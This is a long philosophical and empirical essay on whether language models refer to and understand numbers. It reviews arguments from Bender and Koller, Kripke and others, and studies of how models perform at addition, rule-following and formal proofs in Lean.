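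One could argue that a young child and an adult mean different things by "two." Rips and colleagues give this view some support, since they doubt that children can understand the words for small numbers apart from the rest of the number system. If they are right, the meaning of "two" changes for a child who discovers at six that the numbers never end. A parent who thought her five-year-old knew what two plus two was would then have misunderstood the child, even though the child always got the number of cookies she asked for.

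The sentence about Fs and Gs suggests a better description. To understand it, a person needs the ideas of exactly two, exactly four, and putting together collections that don't overlap. A child who still gives a random handful when asked for four does not yet have all of these. A mathematician who has proved that there is no last number has them, and a child who knows the cardinal principle may well have them too, even if she thinks a million is the last number. On this reading, the second child and the mathematician mean the same by 2+2=4 but disagree about whether the numbers end. They would mean different things only if 2+2=4 also had to express a case of a general function on all the numbers, which few people other than philosophers and logicians require.

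## Whether a system trained on text can refer to numbers

Children learn number words together with things to count, such as cookies, toys and fingers, while language models learn them from text. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of text that often runs to trillions of words. Developers then turn it into a chatbot by training it on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. If Ruth asks such a model for 2+2 and it answers 4, she may still wonder whether its "2" refers to the number two, or to anything.

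In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn the language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A model that has received only text seems to be in the same position.

### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no system can learn meaning from the forms of words alone. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what speakers intend to communicate with it, and this intent is about something outside language.

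"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how the second person will reply to the first. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in the second person's place. It handles small talk well. When the first person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. She is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know which things "bear" and "sticks" stand for.

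In an appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continue the words "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the continuations gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text, because solving it requires interpreting the words in an external world, here arithmetic.

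This prediction has not held up. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) already cited text-trained models that solved complex quantitative problems, and Millière and Buckner report that leading models match or exceed human performance on tests of advanced mathematics. The leading models have had further training, so they aren't pure language models in Bender and Koller's sense. But Millière and Buckner also say that the ability to solve mathematical problems can develop from text prediction alone.

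Bender and Koller could give up their prediction about addition and keep their argument. They say that if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages ever translated as well as other systems, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They could also say that accurate addition doesn't require understanding, as most people already say of pocket calculators. But then they couldn't use a model's wrong sums as evidence that it lacks meaning, as they did with GPT-2.

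Arithmetic may also be unusually easy to learn about from text. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a computer program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, and argue that a model can't learn this from program code alone. They concede that published code often includes tests that pair inputs with outputs, which would give some grounding to a learner equipped to recognise them. Every written sum is a pair of this kind, since "68+57=125" gives two inputs and the output. If numbers are the written signs themselves, as Halbach and Horsten propose, then a text about numbers, unlike one about coconuts, even contains the things it is about.

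### Inheriting a reference

A speaker may be able to refer even to a physical object, such as a coconut, without any contact with it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student, Luke, whose only information about Peano is a sentence that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same words in sand would have said nothing. Luke has never met Peano and has no true belief that distinguishes Peano from Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

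Mandelkern and Linzen draw on Kripke and Putnam, who held that the history of a word's use helps determine what it refers to. The words in a model's training text have such histories. So if the model belongs to the community that produced the text, its "Peano" refers to Peano, and presumably its "2" refers to two if people's "2" does. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to prove that models belong, but they find the usual reasons for excluding them unconvincing. They compare a model to Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and sends his replies. If he learned to converse through it, most people would accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber. But readers may be crediting Izzy with thoughts because he is human.

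The proposal makes reference easy to achieve, which limits what Ruth could learn from it. Luke refers to Peano although he is wrong about him, so a model that always answered 5 to 2+2 might still refer to the number two. It would then be making a false claim about the same number Ruth refers to, without having her concept of addition. A model also can't inherit more than the community has, so if people's use of "+" doesn't rule out a form of quaddition with a very high threshold, the model's borrowed use doesn't either.

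Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised a further difficulty, which Millière and Buckner discuss. Models seem able to introduce new names, such as names for parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters, and no earlier use can explain what these names refer to. A model can also easily write a forty-digit numeral that nobody has written before. But the rules of decimal notation assign a number to every string of digits, so a model that inherited the notation would not need an earlier use of each numeral to explain what it refers to.

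### Words without intentions

The strongest objection to inherited reference comes from Kripke's own account. He held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if their producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have none.

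Hattiangadi and Schoubye's simplest cases involve ambiguity. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, what she meant determines whether she has mentioned an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Similarly, "1+1=10" is true in binary notation and false in decimal, so what someone asserts by writing it depends on which notation she is using. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any set of signs has infinitely many possible interpretations, so even an unambiguous sign has a meaning only if its user follows one set of conventions and not another. The user needn't think about these conventions or be able to state them. It is enough that, for example, her thought that 2+2=4 explains why she writes the equation.

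They give several reasons why a model can't meet even this modest requirement. It receives the same numerical code for "bat" whichever sense the writer meant. Networks of the same type can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the codes indicates that they stand for words. And because the model is trained to predict tokens, any beliefs it has are about which tokens go together.

The first reason leaves out most of what the network does. Millière and Buckner explain that each token starts with a generic list of numbers, which the network revises layer by layer using the surrounding tokens. The "10" in a lesson on binary notation can therefore end up with a different list from the "10" in a recipe. They also warn against concluding that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else. The same reasoning would imply that people do nothing but reproduce, since evolution favours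 creatures that leave offspring.

The second reason is harder to answer, but it applies to people too, since one can also assign many interpretations to Omar's neurons. Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that Sita's concepts have definite contents, so they need to explain what gives a brain state its content and is missing from a network's state. If they appeal to her interactions with bats and windows, the argument is no longer mainly about intentions, and they face the problem of grounding again.

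Other philosophers doubt that intentions are necessary. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design plays the role of the intention Kripke requires, because developers build the model to continue the patterns of past use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on a reference. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a very undemanding intention may be necessary, but object to asking more of models than of young children, who refer to things with words before they can think about reference.

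Lederman and Mahowald compare models to photocopiers, whose copies mean something because the original did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond by imagining a community whose language has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its writings would be identical, so they conclude that the meanings make no difference to what a model writes. For example, if everyone in that community exchanged 2 and 7 as Omar did, its textbooks would contain the same sums as ours. But its children would also learn to write the same sums, and nobody would infer that their numerals were meaningless. So what goes on inside a learner may not determine what its words refer to, as Mandelkern and Linzen already accept.

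If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people can still use a model's answers. They hold that readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, and that readers often gain true beliefs this way. Someone who needs the sum of 68 and 57 is no worse off for pretending. But Ruth would have to conclude that the model doesn't mean addition, no matter how many sums it got right.

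### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think Bender and Koller were wrong to assume that meaning depends on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although there can't be one. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered every possible stamp, such as one made of clear glass or one that intelligent ants make from scent. Something is a stamp because of its connection with paying, letters and delivery. According to conceptual role theories, such connections give a concept its meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text is good evidence of these connections because people's concepts produced it, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

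Number words seem to suit this approach particularly well. Seven comes after six and before eight, and is the sum of three and four, and it is hard to say what more there is to being seven. Piantadosi has also described how a learner that doesn't start with such a structure could acquire it, using a technique named after the logician Alonzo Church. Church represented 2 as the instruction to perform an operation twice. Adding 2 and 2 means performing it twice and then twice more, which has the same effect as the instruction for 4. The instructions combine as numbers do, even though nothing in the system is a number to begin with. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that training could lead a neural network's internal states to combine in the same way.

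The usual objection is that no two people's concepts have exactly the same role. Ruth may connect "two" with her twin sisters, and a model connects it with millions of sentences she has never read. If every connection contributes to the meaning, no one shares a concept with anyone else, and any new belief changes all of a person's concepts. Piantadosi and Hill reply that concepts can be more or less rich. When people discovered that water is H₂O, their concept of water gained connections, but it already had a meaning. On this view, a model's concept of two can overlap with Ruth's, and the overlap can grow.

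That reply still needs a way to decide which connections matter most. Someone who thinks 13 is unlucky surely doesn't mean something different from Ruth by 12+1=13. Arithmetic has a better answer than most subjects do. The two addition equations determine every sum over the ordinary numbers, so we can treat them and the axioms for successor as the core of the role and ignore associations with twins and bad luck. Ruth and the model would then share the concept if both conformed to the core, though she would still have to show that the model does so for all numbers.

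Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a different objection, that a model could follow the rules for "and" perfectly and mean nothing by it unless the strings it joins already have meanings. Suppose someone means "and" by a sign because he infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B". An and-gate has the same structure, with high and low voltages in place of truth and falsehood, but it means nothing by them. Structuralists can resist part of the corresponding argument about numbers, because they think any objects with the right structure can serve as the numbers. But the three-bit adder has the structure of addition modulo 8 and doesn't mean anything by its voltages, so having the structure of the numbers is not enough for referring to them.

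Millière and Buckner identify a more basic doubt, whether statistical connections between words amount to inferences at all. The philosopher Ned Block, on whom Piantadosi and Hill rely, also thought that a concept's role had to include links to perception and action. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that making an assertion requires a position among people who can demand reasons, challenge answers and hold one another responsible, and that a model can't gain this position by becoming more capable. The shopkeeper, not the till, is responsible for a wrong bill, but someone can mean something by an answer without being held responsible for it. Omar would still mean four by "four" if people stopped trusting his sums and no longer corrected them.

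### Numbers have no effects

Everyone in this debate has to explain how words connect with things, and for numbers this is hard to explain even when the speaker is human. In *Mathematical Truth* (1973), Benacerraf argued that an account of mathematical truth must meet two demands, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* calls the semantic and epistemological constraints.

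The semantic constraint is that mathematical sentences should work like other sentences. "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17" appears to have the same form as "There are at least three large cities older than New York". (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 is 1+2+3.) If the sentence about New York is true because certain cities exist, the other should be true because certain numbers exist. The epistemological constraint is that the account should fit a plausible view of how people know things. People know about New York because the city has effects on them, directly or through maps and other people's reports. Numbers, as usually understood, have no effects on anything. So if an account meets the semantic constraint, it is hard to see how anyone could know that 2+2=4. Tait (1986) describes a stronger argument, that people can't even refer to numbers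 if referring to something also requires causal interaction with it.

Causal theories of a machine's reference have the same problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's proposal that a system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of information it received in training. That source could well be coffee in the case of "coffee", but it can't be the number two in the case of "2", because the number two isn't the causal source of any information. Mandelkern and Linzen's histories have a similar gap at the beginning, because nobody ever pointed at the number two and named it.

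If referring to something requires causal contact with it, then neither Ruth nor a model refers to the number two, because neither has had such contact. If Ruth does refer to it, she does so in some other way, and a model's lack of contact with numbers doesn't in itself put it at a disadvantage. By contrast, Ruth has smelled and drunk coffee and a text-trained model hasn't, which may well affect what each of them means by the word. The comparison with Ruth removes one reason for denying that a model refers to numbers, but it doesn't show that the model does, because a model might lack whatever lets people refer to them.

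### Things to count

Counting is the most obvious candidate for what gives number words their content. People never encounter the number two itself, but they often encounter pairs of things. If number words do get their content from counting, as Frege's Constraint might suggest, then a model trained on text may lack what it needs to refer to numbers. It can state that two cups and two more cups make four cups, but it has never set out cups and counted them.

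However, one can count anything, including things in a text. The octopus doesn't need coconuts to learn what "four" means if it can apply the word to shells, its own arms or the messages that come through the cable. Similarly, a model that lists four rivers when Ruth asks for four has acted somewhat like a child who hands over four cookies. One list proves little, though, because the model might have learned only how lists that follow the word "four" usually look. The model also receives tokens rather than letters, so several letters that Ruth could count may reach it as a single item. Still, a text contains many pairs but no coffee, so the lack of other experience is less serious for "two" than for "coffee".

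People also depend heavily on language for exact numbers. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) argues that very few people, if any, could invent number words, but almost everyone learns them easily once they exist. It cites the study of deaf adults in Nicaragua who had no conventional language. If people rely this heavily on number words, learning from words is less peculiar to machines than it seems. But children learn those words while pointing at things and moving them about, so this doesn't show that words alone would be enough.

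Researchers can study the visual side of number separately in models that take in images. Rivière and colleagues compared four models trained only on images with five trained on images and their captions. They showed each model pictures of 1 to 32 white dots or rectangles on a black background and measured how similar its internal representations of different pictures were. In both kinds of model, pictures with the same number of shapes had more similar representations than pictures with different numbers, and the similarity fell as the difference in number grew. This held even when the researchers controlled for the shapes' total area.

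Models trained with captions were slightly more sensitive to number than models trained without them. This might be an effect of language or of the amount of training data, since the captioned models learned from about two billion images and the others from about 14 million. Rivière and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two explanations. They did find that the captioned models were no more sensitive to area, although one might expect them to be if extra data had simply made them better at everything.

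In a 2024 study, Alberto Testolin and colleagues asked four models to say how many objects a picture showed and to draw pictures with a given number of objects. The smaller models made mistakes even with small numbers, and their answers depended heavily on what the objects were. The larger ones came closer to human judgements.

A representation that changes gradually with the number of dots is more like the approximate number system of infants and animals than like counting, so it wouldn't be enough for exact sums. The comparison of pictures also doesn't show that the models use this information. Adding pictures to a model's training may give it something that people have before they learn to count, but its exact arithmetic would still have to come from somewhere else.

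## What a machine's answers show about its grasp of addition

Ruth can type sums into a language model and look at the answers, whether or not its "2" refers to anything. Each correct answer rules out every rival function that gives a different result for those two numbers, but leaves others, such as versions of quaddition that differ from addition only above a higher threshold. A wrong answer would rule out addition if the model never made mistakes. But people make mistakes and still mean addition, so Ruth has to judge whether a wrong answer looks like a mistake in addition or the correct result of some other function.

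### A rival that random sums miss

Some rival functions exist outside philosophy. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent give two small language models the ability to add long numbers. The agent wrote new weights, the numbers that determine how a network responds, instead of training the models on examples. Each of the ten versions it produced got all 3,000 sums in the final test right, 100 for each length from 1 to 30 digits. But the agent reported that all ten can fail when several neighbouring columns each add up to 9. It takes five to eight such columns, depending on the version.

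A 1 carried into a run of columns that each add up to 9 has to travel through all of them. In 4,444,445 + 5,555,555, the last column makes 10 and the six columns to its left each make 9, so the carry passes through all six and the answer is 10,000,000. A mechanism that checks only a few columns to the right will miss it. Long runs are rare in random sums because only one column in ten adds up to 9. A run of five turns up in about one 30-digit sum in 4,000. Another thousand random sums would probably not have exposed the fault, but Ruth could expose it with one sum if she knew which to try. She learns more from sums where a likely rival to addition would give a different answer than from a large number of ordinary ones.

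### Longer numbers

One way to look for such a difference is to make the numbers longer, since the two addition equations apply to numbers of any length. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They tested 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

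Ruth learns more from the mistakes than from the scores. Many are misalignments, in which the model adds like a child who has written one number out of line with the other. Others are what Bie and colleagues call close carry errors, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together the two kinds account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. By Kripke's standard, both kinds are failed attempts at addition.

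GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It receives numbers in blocks of three digits, with a shorter block at the end when digits are left over, and the shorter block seems to make misalignment more likely. It would be odd to conclude that GPT-5 means something different by "+" when numbers have 31 digits instead of 30.

Close carry errors look much like independent slips. If a model has the same chance p of slipping at each close carry, its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is (1−p)ⁿ. With a 2% chance of slipping and 15 close carries, that is about 74%. Bie and colleagues tested this formula on sums with exactly 15 close carries, and it fitted several models well.

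In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models addition and other repetitive tasks, without tools. For every model and task, they rejected the hypothesis that errors are independent. Accuracy fell faster with length than it would have if the rate of slips were constant, then collapsed around a length that differed from model to model. This is compatible with Bie and colleagues' result, though it seems to contradict it. Bie and colleagues held the number of close carries fixed, so their test couldn't show whether the rate of slips is higher in longer sums, and Hou and colleagues found that it is.

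Models trained on sums of limited length show something closer to a threshold. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained Lucie-7B on numbers of up to 30 digits. It then got 98.6% of sums within that range right, but 13.6% with 31 or 32 digits and 2.3% with 33 or 34. A smaller model trained on up to 15 digits fell from 94% to 0.1% as soon as the numbers were longer. Helping a model keep track of digit positions improved accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on up to 20 digits, got none of the sums with 23 or 24 digits right without this help and 34% right with it.

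Barman and colleagues take the collapse as support for Kripke's claim that a finite record of use doesn't determine how to continue. It does show that what these models learned was tied to the lengths they had seen. But the researchers concede that their test doesn't fully distinguish being unable to process a long numeral from being unable to add. Quaddition would also give a definite wrong answer beyond its threshold, whereas a model that fails erratically may not be computing any other function that Ruth could name.

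A model's score also depends on how much it reasons before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions right to 15 digits when set to reason as much as possible, and 76.6% when set to reason as little as possible. For multiplication, the figures were 97.8% and 14.2%. The setting is unlikely to have changed what GPT-5 meant by the multiplication sign. The low scores are more like those of a person multiplying in her head.

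A model may use different methods for different sums. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro varied erratically with the length of the numbers, while the accuracy of two other models followed a smooth curve. When the prompt forced Gemini Pro to split each number into a list of digits and follow a set procedure, its accuracy followed the same kind of curve. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro had been choosing different methods for different lengths. If so, it resembles a person who adds small numbers by counting on and large ones in columns. Using two methods is no reason to think that it computes two different functions.

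### Swapped numbers and strange digits

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025), Yan, Lu and colleagues tested 12 leading models on numbers of up to 20 digits. They argue that a model that has grasped the rule should do equally well whichever number comes first, be able to add when unfamiliar symbols replace the digits, and never do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. They conclude that the models fail all three tests and rely on matching familiar patterns.

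In their first test, Yan and colleagues took 50,000 pairs of numbers and counted how often a model got A+B right but B+A wrong. For some of the smaller models this was about one pair in five. An unreliable model would produce such cases by chance, so they don't by themselves show ignorance of a basic law of addition. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, got about 83% of sums right. If its success with one order were independent of its success with the other, it would get A+B right and B+A wrong in 0.83 × 0.17, or about 14%, of pairs. The actual count was 7,442, or 15%, so the test adds little to what the model's error rate already showed. The model evidently doesn't use one order to check the other, but many people who can add don't do this either.

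The test with unfamiliar signs is harder to explain away. The prompt replaced the digits with letters, such as u for 0, d for 1 and a for 2, so 1996+126=2122 became dcce+dae=adaa. It included the full addition table for the letters, instructions for adding in columns, and two worked examples. Some of the results, as percentages of sums correct, were as follows.

| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
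|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama 70B, trained to reason by DeepSeek | 74.2 | 27.2 |

Yan and colleagues summarise this as a fall to 7.5% or less. Their results show that for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but several other models scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before it answers, stayed furthest above that figure. Results from the two Llama models also suggest that reasoning helps, because the one trained to reason did slightly worse than the other with digits but much better with letters.

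A person could pass this test slowly by changing the letters into digits, adding, and changing the answer back into letters. Most of the models failed, although the prompt told them everything they needed, so their skill in adding was closely tied to the usual digits. But a model could also fail because it didn't learn the notation on the spot or because it misread the strings of letters, which may reach it in blocks of several letters.

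After Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums, it got 97% of them right but none of the sums written in letters. When they trained it on letters instead, it got 31% of those right and none of the ordinary ones. A person learning Roman numerals does not normally lose the ability to add 2 and 2. The model may have started answering everything in letters, but even then it had learned a way to produce strings, not a second way to write sums it could already do.

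The evidence about length is weaker. Yan and colleagues report that many models got worse from four to six digits and better from eight to ten, and they infer that these models use a patchwork of methods. The detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B barely show this recovery. Accuracy falls from 99% for single digits to 79% at nine digits, stays there until thirteen, and ends at 58% at twenty. An uneven curve can also result from how a model receives its numbers, as GPT-5's higher accuracy at multiples of three shows.

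### Forming a rule and following it

Barman and colleagues propose testing whether a model can form a general rule and apply it. They argue that testing the model on new sums isn't enough, because these only add to the finite list of cases it has handled.

In one experiment, ten models were given school problems, such as how much someone earns if she gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a formula with letters for the quantities, here (a−b−c)d. It then received its own formula back and used it to solve a different problem with the same structure, in this case about a laboratory that sells ceramic parts. There were 214 such pairs. When they solved the second problem directly, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B got 91.6% and 90.2% right. When they had to use their own formulas, they got 86.9% and 72.0%. A user who saw only the direct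 answers would not have noticed this difference.

When the second problem contained numbers of up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B still wrote good formulas, but its score fell from 86.9% to 43.5%. Of the 191 problems for which it had found the right formula, it solved 181 with the original numbers and 90 with the large ones. Barman and colleagues conclude that forming a correct rule doesn't ensure applying it correctly. But when they listed the values for Qwen3-32B and let it solve the large problems without a formula, it scored almost the same, 45.3%. It therefore seems to have trouble calculating with long numbers rather than seeing what the formula requires.

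In another experiment, they supplied a rule for addition and asked the models to write down every step. The rule is to add the last digits and any carry, put the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, remove the last digits, and repeat with what is left. For 95+17, the first step gives 2 and a carry of 1, and leaves 9 and 1. The second step gives 1 and another carry of 1, and both go in front of the 2 to make 112. The same rule applies to numbers of any length, but longer numbers need more repetitions.

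When given the rule, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. The larger Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82 to none. When asked for the answer alone, Qwen3-32B got only 26 of the 35-digit sums right, so the rule did help it with long numbers. But instructions for adding in columns, with examples, made most of the smaller models that Yan and colleagues tried less accurate.

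According to the main text of Barman and colleagues' paper, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. An appendix reports no correct records, even when the researchers ignored missing zeros and extra steps at the end. These figures conflict, but on either count most of the correct answers didn't come from the steps the model wrote down. For 55,900+40,560, for example, the model put a 0 in front of the answer at every step, which would have led to 100,000, but then gave the correct sum, 96,460.

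This is good evidence that Qwen3-32B didn't follow the rule it was supposed to. But it reached the right sum in some other way, so the result is poor evidence that it can't add. Schoolchildren who can see the answer also invent the working their teacher wants. For Ruth, the result is a reason not to treat a model's account of its steps as a record of how it got the answer.

These tests also face the difficulty that led Barman and colleagues to propose them. Applying a formula to 214 new problems, or a rule to numbers of up to 35 digits, still covers only finitely many cases, so Kripke's sceptic can suggest a rival rule that departs from the intended one after 35 repetitions. The tests are still useful because they separate abilities that a single score combines, such as finding a formula and calculating with it.

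### A world without zero

A model might also show its grasp of number by extending it. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) asked whether a small language model could discover zero. They trained networks on 10,000 additions and subtractions of up to four single digits, such as 2−1+4+5=10. None of the problems included the number 0 or had it as the answer, so the digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers like 10. The networks then had to solve problems such as 3−3 and 2+6+0.

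The networks' accuracy on problems without zero became very high, but their accuracy on problems with zero didn't improve at all, however long the training went on. The same was true of networks that had first learned English from text the researchers had stripped of arithmetic, and of two larger published models with a billion weights each.

The results improved greatly when Zeng and colleagues included a few problems with zero in the training. With 64 of them, the network that had learned English got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. A network that hadn't learned English needed about twice as many examples to do as well. Language therefore seems to help, as Carey and others believe it helps children, though the study doesn't establish how.

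When the researchers left out digits other than 0, the networks coped best with those in the middle of the range, and 9 was almost as hard as 0. In a number system with eight digits, the hardest were 0 and 7. The networks seem able to fill a gap between digits they know but not to go beyond the first or last. This limits their ability to discover zero, but the difficulty has less to do with the idea of nothing than the paper's title implies.

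In formal arithmetic, addition starts from x+0=x, but a network trained in this way can add 2 and 2 without that equation. People could also do so before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628, and hardly anyone would deny that they understood 2+2=4. A network that fails to discover zero could therefore still have the concepts of two, four and putting together.

### From failing a test to lacking a concept

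People who have the concept of addition would fail such tests too. An accountant who had to add two 60-digit numbers in her head and say only the answer would almost certainly get it wrong. On paper she would do far better, though she might still drop a carry. If her mistakes don't show that she lacks the concept, a model's mistakes under similar conditions don't show that it does.

These studies often tested models under such conditions. Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer. Barman and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' ability to reason at length and tested mostly small models. Zeng and colleagues mainly used networks no larger than GPT-2, a model from 2019. Gemini 2.5 Pro made few mistakes when it could run code, and those came from not using the code or miscopying the result. The code did the adding, but the model had to recognise that the question called for a sum, as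 a person using a calculator does, and write a program for it.

The strongest systems now work on research-level mathematics. FrontierMath is the research organisation Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems. When its most difficult tier appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and had then solved the only remaining problem in the tier that no AI had solved.

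None of the studies above tested GPT-6 Astra or any other system released in 2026. The newest models tested on long sums were GPT-5 and its contemporaries. The most capable model tested on addition with letters was an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did far better than the rest. The results therefore don't show that the best current systems fail these tests.

Success at hard mathematics doesn't show that an AI system can add in an invented notation. Bie and colleagues point out that people learn arithmetic first and build the rest of mathematics on it. AI systems from Google and OpenAI had already won medals at mathematical olympiads when the models in this study were getting long sums wrong. A system probably couldn't solve research problems about numbers using only remembered sums, but its ability to add in an invented notation still has to be tested separately.

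The studies also score each answer without checking whether the model would take it back after a recount, as Omar might take back his 28 for 19+19. This matters a great deal with people. A model that corrected itself would be treating its first answer as a mistake. One that defended the 28, or gave up correct answers just as readily when someone objected, would have a much weaker grasp of addition than its score suggests.

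### Proofs that a computer can check

A general proof covers every number at once, which no list of sums can do. Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Lean confirms 2+2=4 by working through the definition of addition, much as the three-step proof does. If a model proves in Lean that x+y=y+x for all natural numbers, the law holds even for numbers too long for anyone to type. Zeng and colleagues note that such proofs have also become ideal training material, since a computer can verify them.

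But Lean checks only that a formula follows from the definitions, and the definitions may not be the ones a reader expects. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers has to give a natural number for every pair, and there is no natural number below 0. Its definition uses an operation, pred, that gives the number before, except that pred(0) is 0. The two equations are x − 0 = x and x − S(y) = pred(x − y). So:

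1. 2 − 1 = pred(2 − 0) = pred(2) = 1.
2. 2 − 2 = pred(2 − 1) = pred(1) = 0.
3. 2 − 3 = pred(2 − 2) = pred(0) = 0.

Lean's minus sign gives the same result as ordinary subtraction when the second number is no larger than the first, and gives 0 otherwise. It closely resembles quaddition, except that its designers chose it openly and for convenience. Anyone who wants 2−3 to be −1 can tell Lean to use the integers, which include negative numbers.

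Somebody who forgets that subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below 0 can easily write a formula that doesn't express what they meant. They may write (x−y)+y=x to state that taking away a number and adding it back changes nothing, but this is false for Lean's natural numbers, because 2−3 is 0 and so (2−3)+3 is 3. The wrong formula can also be provable. If a problem asks whether an account that holds $2 and pays out $3 ends up below zero, a formula about natural numbers lets a model prove that it doesn't. Lean is right to accept the proof, which is valid, but the formula misstates the problem.

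Something similar happened in late 2025 with a problem of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 on a list that the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps online. The problem is, roughly, whether every large enough number is a sum of different powers of certain given numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. Aristotle, a system built by the start-up Harmonic, found a proof, and Lean verified it. But the question that Erdős and his co-authors published in 1996 is much harder, because it doesn't count 1 as a power, although 3⁰ is 1. Erdős had left out this restriction when he stated the problem elsewhere, and the formal version left it out too, so Aristotle's proof didn't settle the harder question. Because the restriction was already missing from the English wording, even a faithful translation into Lean would have failed to state the problem the mathematicians intended.

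A machine that produces a correct formal proof has shown that it can reason from definitions, or at least search for such reasoning until the checker accepts it. To find out whether it understands the formula as people do, Ruth has to ask about more than the proof. She might ask what 2−3 is in Lean's natural numbers and what it is in a bank account, and why the answers differ. She might also give it a formal statement with a condition missing and see whether it notices that the problem has become too easy. To notice this, it would have to compare the statement with what its writer meant, which Lean doesn't do.

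## What a machine's internal workings show about its number concepts

A person or a language model can get a sum right by adding or by remembering the answer, and it is often impossible to tell which from the answer alone. With a language model, researchers can investigate further by recording the activity of the whole network while it works on a sum, changing part of that activity and observing what happens to the answer. Nobody can do this with a human brain in anything like the same detail.

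### Adding by turning

On a dial with ten places, marked 0 to 9, each step is 36 degrees, so 2 is a turn of 72 degrees from 0. A second turn of 72 degrees ends at 144 degrees, which is the place marked 4.

A network has no dial, but it can store a place on one as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. For 72 degrees these are about 0.31 and 0.95. Two formulas from school trigonometry give the coordinates after a turn of a followed by a turn of b:

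cos(a+b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a+b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

When a and b are both 72 degrees, the results are about −0.81 and 0.59, which are the coordinates of the point at 144 degrees. So a network that can multiply and add coordinates can add angles.

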